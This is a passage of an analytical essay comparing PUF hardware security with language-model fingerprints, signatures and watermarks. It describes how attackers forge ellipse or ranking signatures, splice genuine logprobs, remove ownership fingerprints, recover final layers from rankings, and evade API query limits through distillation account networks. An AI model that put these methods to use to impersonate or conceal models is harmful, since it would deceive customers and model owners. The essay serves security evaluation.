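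They tried to speed up the fitting themselves. Fitting needs memory proportional to d⁴, which ruled out GPUs for large models, and approximate methods were much less accurate. But on a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64, their method closely recovered the ellipse. A large model's signature is harder to forge only because the same calculation becomes too big.

This is why they describe the hardness as "only polynomial, far from a cryptographic security guarantee". With a cipher, each extra bit of key roughly doubles the work of trying every key. Developers can't strengthen a model's ellipse this way, because they choose the hidden size for other reasons. Faster ways of solving equations might also bring the fitting time down towards d⁴, though nobody knows whether that limit is attainable. For a hidden size of 4,096, dividing the estimated fitting time of 254 years by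 d² would leave about eight minutes. The researchers also can't rule out a way to find new points on the ellipse without fitting it.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, repeated the recovery on toy models with a hidden size of 64 and described the work as "not a new attack". Adding noise to the scores increased the error in the recovered final layer proportionally, but the hidden size remained visible at every noise level tested. A provider could therefore use noise to protect its ellipse, but the noise would also push genuine outputs off the ellipse.

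### Splicing and the shared key

The ellipse check treats each generation step separately, so an attacker could save genuine logprobs from many conversations and arrange them so that the most probable tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote. Every step would still pass. Finlayson and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest two defences. The provider could give the verifier a database of every output it has produced, but this might be prohibitively expensive. The verifier could instead use a program that reconstructs the earlier text from logprobs, since spliced steps would give inconsistent reconstructions. The researchers don't report testing either defence on spliced outputs.

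A PUF server chooses a new challenge each time, but the ellipse check works without the prompt, so it can't show which question the model was answering or when it answered.

The ellipse also works as a shared secret. The researchers compare it to a message authentication code, a cryptographic tag that sender and recipient compute with the same key, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Likewise, a verifier who holds the ellipse could forge the model's logprobs for any text. Anyone can do this with an open model, because its final layer is public, and a leak of the weights would let people do the same with a closed model.

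The researchers imagine a law that requires providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs. The user would need to have kept the logprobs, and both sides would have to trust the third party not to forge evidence. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered access to logprobs, and only for a few models. The researchers acknowledge that zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger guarantees, but the signature requires no extra work from the provider.

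### Rankings that a model can't produce

The ranking signature needs only the order of the tokens from most to least probable. Four tokens can appear in 24 orders, but the toy model can produce only 12 of them. For example, it cannot produce the order A, B, C, D. B scores higher than C only if x is negative, and A then scores higher than B only if y is negative too. But when both are negative, D has the highest score, so it cannot come last.

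A ranking is feasible if some hidden state would produce it. For a random matrix with seven tokens and a hidden state of three numbers, 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings are feasible, or 7 per cent. With 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 400 numbers, about 4.4 × 10²⁶⁰⁸ of more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰ rankings are feasible. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues prove that the feasible share shrinks faster than exponentially as the hidden size increases, provided the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the hidden size. At large sizes, a ranking from one random matrix is therefore extremely unlikely to be feasible for another.

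The final layers of real models aren't random, so the researchers also tested the signature on trained models. They took 100 complete rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model with a hidden size of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. For each ranking, they counted how many top tokens they had to include before another model could no longer produce it. An untrained random matrix failed within the first 100 tokens. Related models of the same size could match more, but nearly all failed before about 512.

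The exception was the target model after one more training step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122. It matched more than 512 of the top tokens, but none of the 100 complete rankings was feasible for it. For a larger model, Olmo 3 8B, the researchers tried a single ranking against the version trained to follow instructions. The ranking became infeasible at 2,481 of 100,352 tokens.

The verifier checks a ranking with a linear program, a standard calculation that here searches for a hidden state that would produce the ranking. For Olmo 3 8B, each check took two to three minutes. The researchers suggest using these checks to investigate supposed leaks. If someone publishes weights and says they came from a closed model, a verifier can collect a few rankings from that model's API and check whether the published final layer could have produced them.

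### Proof of hardness

To forge a ranking signature in this sense, an attacker has to build a matrix that allows the same rankings as the target model. The proof that this is hard uses matrices with only two columns, like the toy model's. Imagine the toy model's hidden state as an arrow that starts by pointing along the x-axis and then rotates anticlockwise. In half a turn, the model produces these rankings in order:

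ACBD → CABD → CBAD → BCAD → BCDA → BDCA → DBCA

Each change swaps two neighbouring tokens. Every pair swaps exactly once, so the last ranking is the reverse of the first. The second half-turn gives the reverses of the rankings in between, which makes 12 in total.

A list with these properties is called a simple allowable sequence. In 1882 Perrin conjectured that every such sequence could be produced by some arrangement of points in the plane, with each point representing a row of the matrix. Goodman and Pollack disproved this a century later with a sequence of five elements known as the "bad pentagon". Hoffmann and Merckx (2018), in *A universality theorem for allowable sequences with applications*, showed how hard it is in general to tell which sequences are possible. They translated systems of polynomial equations and inequalities into sequences, using small groups of points to represent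 addition and multiplication. Points in the plane can produce the resulting sequence exactly when the system has a solution in real numbers.

The complexity class ∃ℝ, pronounced "exists R", contains the problems that can be efficiently turned into a question of this kind. One example is the art gallery problem, which asks whether a given number of guards can watch every part of a building with many corners. The guards may stand anywhere, so their positions can be arbitrary real numbers, which may be difficult to write down exactly. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) explains that ∃ℝ contains all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers think ∃ℝ is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

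Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues then suppose that a program could efficiently find a matrix for any set of rankings that has one. Anyone could give this program a simple allowable sequence, request a two-column matrix, and check whether it succeeded. This would solve the problem that Hoffmann and Merckx had proved to be as hard as any in ∃ℝ. Finding the matrix is therefore ∃ℝ-hard, even for an attacker who knows every feasible ranking of the target.

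A forger knows that a suitable matrix exists, because the target model has one, but the theorem still applies. A program that worked efficiently whenever a matrix existed could also be used to identify the impossible sequences, because it would fail on them. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can work for every set of rankings.

### Worst-case hardness and trained models

The theorem proves only worst-case hardness, so the rankings of an actual language model might still be easy to fit. Unlike the lattice PUF, the ranking signature has no proof that links the hardness of typical instances to that of the hardest ones. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no average-case results for ∃ℝ problems, and that ∃ℝ-hardness isn't known to give cryptographic security.

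The hard cases in the proof also look nothing like a language model. They have two hidden numbers instead of thousands, and their points sit at positions chosen to encode equations. These cases show that no efficient method works on all matrices, but they don't rule out one that works only on matrices with 4,096 columns from ordinary training.

The researchers cite Erickson, van der Hoog and Miltzow (2019), *Smoothing the gap between NP and ∃ℝ*, among others, to argue that ∃ℝ problems are hard in practice too, but that paper only partly supports them. Erickson and colleagues took the worst possible inputs and shifted the numbers slightly at random. For many ∃ℝ-complete problems, a solution to the shifted version needed only a modest number of digits, so it can be checked quickly, as in NP. They concluded that the inputs separating these problems from NP are contrived.

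van der Hoog, Miltzow and van Schaik (2019), in *Smoothed Analysis of Order Types*, give figures for a closely related problem. An order type records, for every three points, whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise, and an allowable sequence determines the order type of its points. In the worst case, drawing n points with a given order type requires a grid whose width grows doubly exponentially with n. If every point in a unit square moves randomly by up to a distance δ, a width of about n³/δ is very likely to be enough. For 100 points and a δ of 0.01, that is about 100 million, so nine digits per coordinate would do.

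Training is noisy, so a model's final layer probably resembles the randomly shifted points more than the contrived ones. If so, a real model gets little benefit from the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ over NP. Forging its signature could still be very hard, because a solution that is short and quick to check can take impractically long to find. But no theorem establishes that forgery is hard for trained models.

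The direct evidence comes from a small experiment. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues generated rankings from a random matrix with 128 tokens and 64 hidden numbers, then used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to fit a new matrix to them. This generally failed with more than 50 rankings, but three of five attempts succeeded with 48. The researchers tested each successful matrix on 2,000 other rankings from the original matrix, and it could not produce any of them.

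Five attempts with one general-purpose method can't establish much about resistance to forgery. Modeling attacks on PUFs can look useless until the attacker has enough challenge-response pairs, and 48 rankings may be too few to determine the matrix. The experiment shows that gradient descent gets stuck before it can use more data, but a method designed for this problem might not. The experiment also shows that an attacker can sometimes fit a small set of known rankings, so a verifier should always test a suspect matrix on rankings its supplier hasn't seen.

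### Forged parameters and forged outputs

The two papers define forgery differently. Forging the ellipse signature means producing one new output that passes the check, while forging the ranking signature means producing a matrix that imposes the same constraints as the real one. A forger with such a matrix could make false outputs, but there might be an easier way to make them. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues say that whether outputs can be forged is still an open question for both signatures, and that the ellipse paper only speculated about it.

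The definition suits the case of the leaked weights because the person who publishes them has to supply a complete matrix, and the verifier can test it on as many new rankings as needed. The relevant attack is forging the parameters, which the theorem addresses only in the worst case.

In a dispute over a harmful answer, the user would supply the rankings, which would only have to be feasible for the provider's model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such rankings are hard to invent. The feasibility check also doesn't prevent someone from splicing genuine rankings together, because it tests each step separately and doesn't use the prompt.

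The title of the ranking paper uses "unforgeable" for a worst-case result about parameters. Cryptographers normally use the word in a stronger sense. For example, the watermark proof by Lin and colleagues covers forged outputs and applies to randomly chosen keys. Some PUF proofs had a weakness similar to that of the ranking result, in that they were correct but covered too narrow a range of attacks.

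As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful forgery of either signature for a large closed model. That is only weak evidence of security, because both papers are recent and there is little sign that anyone has seriously tried. XOR PUFs looked promising for eight years before Becker's attack.

### Approximate weights from rankings

Providers have restricted access to logprobs partly because logprobs can reveal a model's final layer. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues found that complete token rankings reveal an approximation of the same layer, even when the probabilities are hidden. Tokens whose scores tend to rise and fall together also move up and down the rankings together, and this pattern reflects the layer's weights. Their mathematical argument assumes that the hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution and that every token's score varies by about the same amount.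 In Pythia 70M, the first assumption was only roughly true, while the second held for most tokens.

With enough rankings, the method recovered the hidden size and approximated the true final layer fairly closely, even using hidden states from real documents. But the copy was much too coarse to forge the signature. Its feasible rankings hardly overlapped with the target's, and random rankings became infeasible after 360 to 390 tokens, sooner than for the model's own final checkpoint. The error fell so slowly that a nearly perfect copy seemed to require an exponential number of rankings, if it was possible at all.

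In the measurements, one attack on one small model obtained confidential information but could not forge the signature. This is better evidence than the researchers' claim that the failure is inevitable in theory, given the hardness of forgery. That claim goes too far, because a worst-case theorem can't guarantee that an attack will fail on a particular model.

A provider can limit the leak by returning only the top k tokens. For Pythia 70M, any k between about 370 and 16,000 exposed the signature while keeping the recovered matrix less accurate than the final layer of a closely related public model. At the lower end of that range, half of the 100 test rankings were feasible for the related model too, so a verifier would need to check several rankings. The researchers suggest setting k equal to the hidden size, which for Olmo 3 8B means listing 4,096 tokens at every step. They also warn that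 an interface can expose rankings without returning them, for example by letting users ban particular tokens.

### Signatures and derived models

A single training step made all 100 of Pythia's complete rankings infeasible. This sensitivity helps identify an exact version of a model. The ellipse signature also distinguished two successive checkpoints of Olmo 2. A customer who had recorded the signature of an API's model could notice if the provider replaced the model with an updated version that wrote in much the same style.

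The same sensitivity makes signatures unsuitable for tracing derived models. A host who stole a model could erase either signature with a small update to the final layer, without making the model worse. Fine-tuning an open model would normally change the signature too, even if the developer didn't intend it. A mismatch therefore shows that the final layers differ, but not that the models were developed independently. Finlayson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and hope that future work will find signatures that are harder to remove.

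The ranking test detects some similarity between related models. Models more similar to the target matched more of its top tokens before failing, and Pythia's final checkpoint matched more than a model trained separately on slightly different data. But the researchers used this to measure how distinctive the signature was, and didn't test whether it could trace deliberately altered copies.

Both papers state that changing a model's weights erases its signature, but this applies only to the weights that determine the signature. The ellipse depends on W, γ and β, and the set of feasible rankings depends on W alone. A developer who retrained all the earlier layers but left the final ones unchanged would keep both signatures. Finlayson and colleagues expect quantization not to affect the ellipse, because developers generally don't quantize the final layer. But the ranking signature changed completely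 when Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues lowered the precision of Pythia's weights.

A match is therefore good evidence that two models share a final layer, but it doesn't show that the rest is the same. A provider could quantize or retrain the earlier layers of the advertised model, and the customer's signature check would still pass. Outputs also can't reveal every weight. In one of Khilar's toy models, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in an earlier layer's matrix could change without affecting any output.

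## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The table compares the three PUF cases with the four kinds of model fingerprint. The last column gives the time from publication or launch to a successful attack or, for unbroken designs, to December 2026.

| Case | Claim | Attacker the designers assumed | What broke or still stands | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter and XOR arbiter PUFs | Known responses don't reveal the others | Learns from the values of collected responses | The plain design broke first, then ever larger XOR versions | 2 years (plain), 8 years (large XOR) |
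| Commercial RFID tags | Nobody can clone a tag | Has to predict every response separately | All ten tags tested broke | 7 years after PUF tags first went on sale |
| Interpose and lattice PUFs | A proof of security | Interpose: uses known attacks. Lattice: can't choose challenges | The Interpose PUF broke, the lattice PUF stands | 4 months (Interpose), 6 years so far (lattice) |
| Ownership fingerprints | The fingerprint survives changes to the model | Isn't trying to remove it | Removal worked every time on eight of ten schemes, and usually on the other two | Under 2 years |
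| Checks on an API's model | A few answers identify the model | Doesn't alter a model to pass | Small models passed LLMmap, but not model equality testing with 1,000 answers | About 2 years |
| Watermarks | The watermark shows which model wrote a text | Doesn't have the key | Green lists broke, SynthID broke in some tests, the watermark built on digital signatures stands | About 1 year (green lists) |
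| Final-layer signatures | Forgery is impractical (ellipse) or hard in the worst case (rankings) | Sees logprobs or rankings | No published forgery for a large model | 14 months (ellipse) and 6 months (rankings) so far |

These times partly reflect how soon anyone tried an attack. Three of the Interpose PUF's designers helped attack it within months, while hardly anyone seems to have tried to forge a ranking signature.

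### Three recurring causes

Designers usually estimated the difficulty of an attack from the best method they knew. In 2010, Rührmair and colleagues judged that an XOR PUF with eight arbiters of 512 stages was beyond their methods. Rührmair, Xu and colleagues later attacked XOR PUFs with up to 16 arbiters and up to 512 stages, implemented on FPGAs, in *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels for Physical Unclonable Functions*. They measured the chip's power use or timing to estimate how many arbiters had output a 1, but not which ones. Using that count kept the effort of the attack from growing exponentially with the number of arbiters.

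The earlier estimate was reasonable for an attacker who sees only responses. The new attack needed physical access, and it needed careful measurement because the raw power traces of 30 different patterns looked too alike to tell apart. But a buyer who reads that a design is "secure" may not notice that the claim does not cover an attacker with physical access.

A second cause was information that designers had overlooked. Unstable responses and neighbouring challenges revealed how close the race between signals inside the chip had been. Ownership fingerprints made a model assign suspiciously high probabilities to its secret answers, and the word preferences of green-list watermarks showed up in ordinary text. In each case, the designers had allowed the attacker the necessary access but had not worked out how much it would reveal.

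The third cause, approximate matching, explains fewer of the failures. The RFID tags' check accepted a rough imitation because genuine tags were unreliable, and LLMmap likewise looks for the closest known model. But the Interpose PUF also broke in simulations without noise, where a verifier could have required an exact match. A looser matching threshold makes a model fingerprint harder to remove but easier to forge, so adjusting the threshold can't solve both problems.

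### Size, query limits and new questions

Language models are far more complex than PUFs. A 64-stage arbiter PUF has 65 unknown numbers and the recommended Interpose PUF has about 725, while even the smallest models in the experiments on ownership fingerprints had about a billion parameters. Nobody could learn a billion parameters from a few thousand answers. Zhang and colleagues' proof also suggests that a small model, modified using little compute, can't match a larger one on every input.

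But a forger needs to match only what the test examines. One version of LLMmap reduces a model's answers to 384 numbers, whatever the size of the model. A larger model's fingerprint is harder to forge when the test depends on the model's size. With the ellipse signature, for example, the number of outputs a forger needs grows with the square of the hidden size.

An API owner can also require accounts, cap each account's queries and look for suspicious patterns, whereas Becker's tags answered any reader that came close enough. Some PUF systems have similar protection. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues note in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that collecting enough challenge-response pairs may be impossible in practice, depending on the implementation.

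Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns shows how attackers get around such limits. The campaigns made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account, which may not look unusual for a business customer. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

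Whether limits on this scale stop a forger depends on the fingerprint. One of the watermark forgers needed 24 million tokens, or 48,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That is less than a third of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three. Recovering the ellipse of a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would take about 34 billion queries, roughly 2,000 times the total for all three campaigns.

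Query limits help whoever runs the API, who may be the suspect rather than the victim. When a customer audits a provider, for example, the provider can limit the customer's queries. If the advertised model is open, the provider can also run it privately and collect as many answers as it likes.

A verifier can also change the questions, while a PUF's delays are fixed at manufacture. Two studies from 2026 suggest that keeping some questions unused helps protect a fingerprint from removal. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the attacker obtained half of the secret questions and trained the model to stop giving the expected answers. With enough training, the leaked questions stopped working completely, but in the more robust versions of the scheme, the model still gave at least 70 or 80 per cent of the expected answers to the questions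 that had not leaked.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests a fingerprint based on a model's internal computations. The attacker knew the whole method but not the owner's private test inputs, so they used substitute inputs to train the model to evade the fingerprint. This worked on the substitutes but much less well on the private inputs. For one model, a stronger attack barely improved the evasion and badly damaged the model's performance.

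Both results come from the schemes' own designers, who could test only the attacks they had thought of. Both also concern removal. New questions of a familiar kind help less against forgery, because GhostPrint's imitators passed without having seen the exact questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the test over time, and found that a provider could keep adapting its imitator. A verifier would probably gain more from a different kind of question, asked before the provider can prepare for it.

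### Designs that survived

The published record exaggerates how often designs fail, because a successful attack is easier to publish than a series of unsuccessful ones. The seven cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since they were chosen partly for their attacks. Reviews of a whole group of designs give a fairer picture. In *Secure Lightweight Entity Authentication with Strong PUFs*, Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2014) compared eight protocols to give an overview of the field rather than to collect failures. They concluded that they "cannot support the use of any proposal in its current form". Some of their objections concerned practicality, so not all eight had necessarily been broken.

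The optical PUF that Pappu and colleagues built in 2002 has a better record. It was a small block of clear epoxy containing randomly placed glass spheres. A laser shone through the block, and a camera recorded the pattern of light on the other side. Each challenge was a position and angle of the beam, and there were about 24 billion challenges with unrelated responses. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (Lachner, 2023) reports that nobody had published a successful machine-learning attack on this design by December 2022.

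That makes 20 years without a published break, but Lachner also says there is little research on attacks against optical PUFs. The design is hard to shrink because the laser needs precise positioning. A more practical version replaced the moving laser with light sources that switch on and off, and attackers who had the raw light patterns were able to model it very accurately.

Weak PUFs have held up well against purely numerical attacks. In the common design that uses the power-up state of static memory (SRAM), each cell settles almost independently of its neighbours, so knowing some cells doesn't help to predict the rest. But attackers have copied these PUFs physically. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam to edit a chip's circuit so that it gave the same response as their own test PUF, without having to reproduce the manufacturing flaws behind the original response.

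Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) cloned SRAM PUFs without opening the chip. Their attack relied on memory keeping its contents briefly after the power goes off, and they confirmed it on two implementations. Other researchers used a laser to read the power-up pattern through the back of a chip.

Helfmeier and colleagues explain that the reliability that manufacturers want also makes tampering harder to notice. An attacker can remove up to 99 per cent of the chip's thickness without changing the PUF's response, or ignore the PUF and read the protected data after the chip has decrypted it. "Unclonable" was literally wrong for this widely used kind of weak PUF, although the attacker needs the chip and often laboratory equipment.

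Controlled PUFs, which must correct errors in their responses before hashing them, have a mixed record. Rührmair and colleagues cite a 2011 side-channel attack that worked only on certain types of PUF error-correcting circuits. *Secure Lightweight Entity Authentication with Strong PUFs* lists the 2002 controlled-PUF protocol among the eight that its reviewers could not support.

A provider can't hide a language model's raw responses the way weak and controlled PUFs hide theirs, because those responses are the product. The provider can still hide a watermark's signing key, which then needs the same protection as a key inside a chip.

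### Exact copies and replayed outputs

A PUF is meant to identify one physical object, but a model fingerprint can at best identify a set of weights. Unlike a chip's manufacturing flaws, weights are a file that anyone who obtains it can copy exactly. An exact copy passes every test of the model's behaviour, including both signature checks. This helps an owner who is looking for stolen copies, but a match can't show who is running the model or whether they have permission.

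Forgers of model fingerprints also have less to build. Becker needed an emulator that a reader would accept as a tag, whereas a dishonest API provider only has to send text. The provider can also train a model towards the answers that a test expects, using the same tools that developers routinely use to adapt language models.

Copying is easier still when the test works on finished outputs, because the verifier has no new challenge to send. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) examines a watermark in the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Without a secret key, an attacker who had observed a single run could forge the watermark every time. At the default setting, a key reduced the forgery success rate to about 21 per cent. But an attacker who copied the agent's genuine actions still passed about 83 per cent of the time. The detector correctly traced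 those actions to the agent, but couldn't detect that someone else was repeating them.

The PUF comparison is most useful for judging fingerprint tests, because it gives good reason to doubt a test that examines only a small part of a model's behaviour. It is weak evidence that someone could copy a whole frontier model from its answers.

### How imitators change the value of a match

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a genuine model passes a test 95 per cent of the time, an ordinary impostor passes 0.1 per cent of the time, and a skilled imitator passes as often as the genuine model. The value of a match then depends on how many impostors bother to imitate:

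| Share of impostors who imitate | Impostors that pass, out of 10,000 | A match multiplies the odds that the model is genuine by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 950 |
| 1% | 105 | about 91 |
| 10% | 959 | about 10 |

The multiplier is the genuine model's pass rate divided by the average pass rate of all impostors. If 10 per cent of impostors are imitators, that average is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 9.59%, so the multiplier is 95 divided by 9.59, or about 10. If the customer starts with even odds, a match leaves about a 9 per cent chance that the model is an impostor, compared with 0.1 per cent if there are no imitators.

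If 1 per cent of impostors are imitators, making the test ten times better at rejecting ordinary impostors would raise the multiplier only from 91 to 99. Reducing the imitators' pass rate from 95 to 50 per cent instead would raise it to about 159. Repeating the same test doesn't help much, because a good imitator tends to pass again.

A failed test is still nearly as informative when a few hosts imitate the genuine model's fingerprint. The genuine model fails 5 per cent of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the model is genuine by about 20 if no host running a different model imitates the fingerprint, and by about 18 if 10 per cent do. In a search for stolen models, it is instead failures that become less informative, because some hosts remove the fingerprint.

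Real tests can be much weaker than this one, even when nobody cheats. In the GhostPrint experiments, LLMmap accepted the genuine Gemma model 92 per cent of the time and the unaltered smaller model 12 per cent of the time. A match would therefore multiply the odds that the model is genuine rather than the smaller one by less than eight. If 10 per cent of such impostors used the imitator, which passed 95 per cent of the time, the multiplier would fall to about 4.5.

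Laboratory experiments can measure these pass rates, but not the share of impostors who imitate. That share depends on how much a dishonest provider stands to gain, how much the attack costs, and whether somebody has made it easy to use.

### AI-found algorithms and "no known method"

Several fingerprints rely on nobody knowing an efficient way to forge them. AI systems now find algorithms that experts had missed, including for problems that researchers had used to judge how hard other problems are. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2.

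*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) proved that assumption false with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The exponent fell to 1.9992. For a related problem, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, it fell from 3 to 2.9995. About six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm and extended it to finding any fixed odd number of terms that add up to zero.

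The practical gain is tiny. If we ignore constant factors, the new exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, and it would halve them only for a list whose length is a 377-digit number. A security estimate based on the old running time would therefore still be almost exactly right.

The assumption had looked well supported. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on a theory blog, reproduces a draft from two years earlier that gave many failed attempts as one reason to believe it, while noting that this was "not mathematical evidence". About 15 to 20 other problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, which gave researchers more reason to think the barrier was real. When the assumption proved false, one new algorithm led to faster algorithms for many problems because of those equivalences.

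The algorithm modifies a matrix-multiplication method from 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods without success. A new way of using a known method also broke the Interpose PUF.

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle about satisfying many conditions at once, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with its algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives no new results for some other well-known hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and is far from giving fast algorithms for all of NP.

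The ellipse signature is the fingerprint most exposed to this kind of progress, because its security depends on the exponent in a d⁶ running time. An improvement as small as the one for 3SUM would cut the running time by less than 1 per cent for a hidden size of 4,096. But a fall to d⁴, which Finlayson and colleagues could not rule out, would cut it from centuries to minutes.

The lattice PUF and the watermark built on digital signatures rely on problems that these algorithms don't solve. Cryptographers have studied those problems for a long time, but 3SUM had also resisted decades of work, so a problem's age alone is now weaker evidence that it is hard. An efficient solution to learning with errors would also break every design that depends on it.

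P versus NP remains open, and a proof that P and NP differ would still settle only the worst case for ranking signatures.
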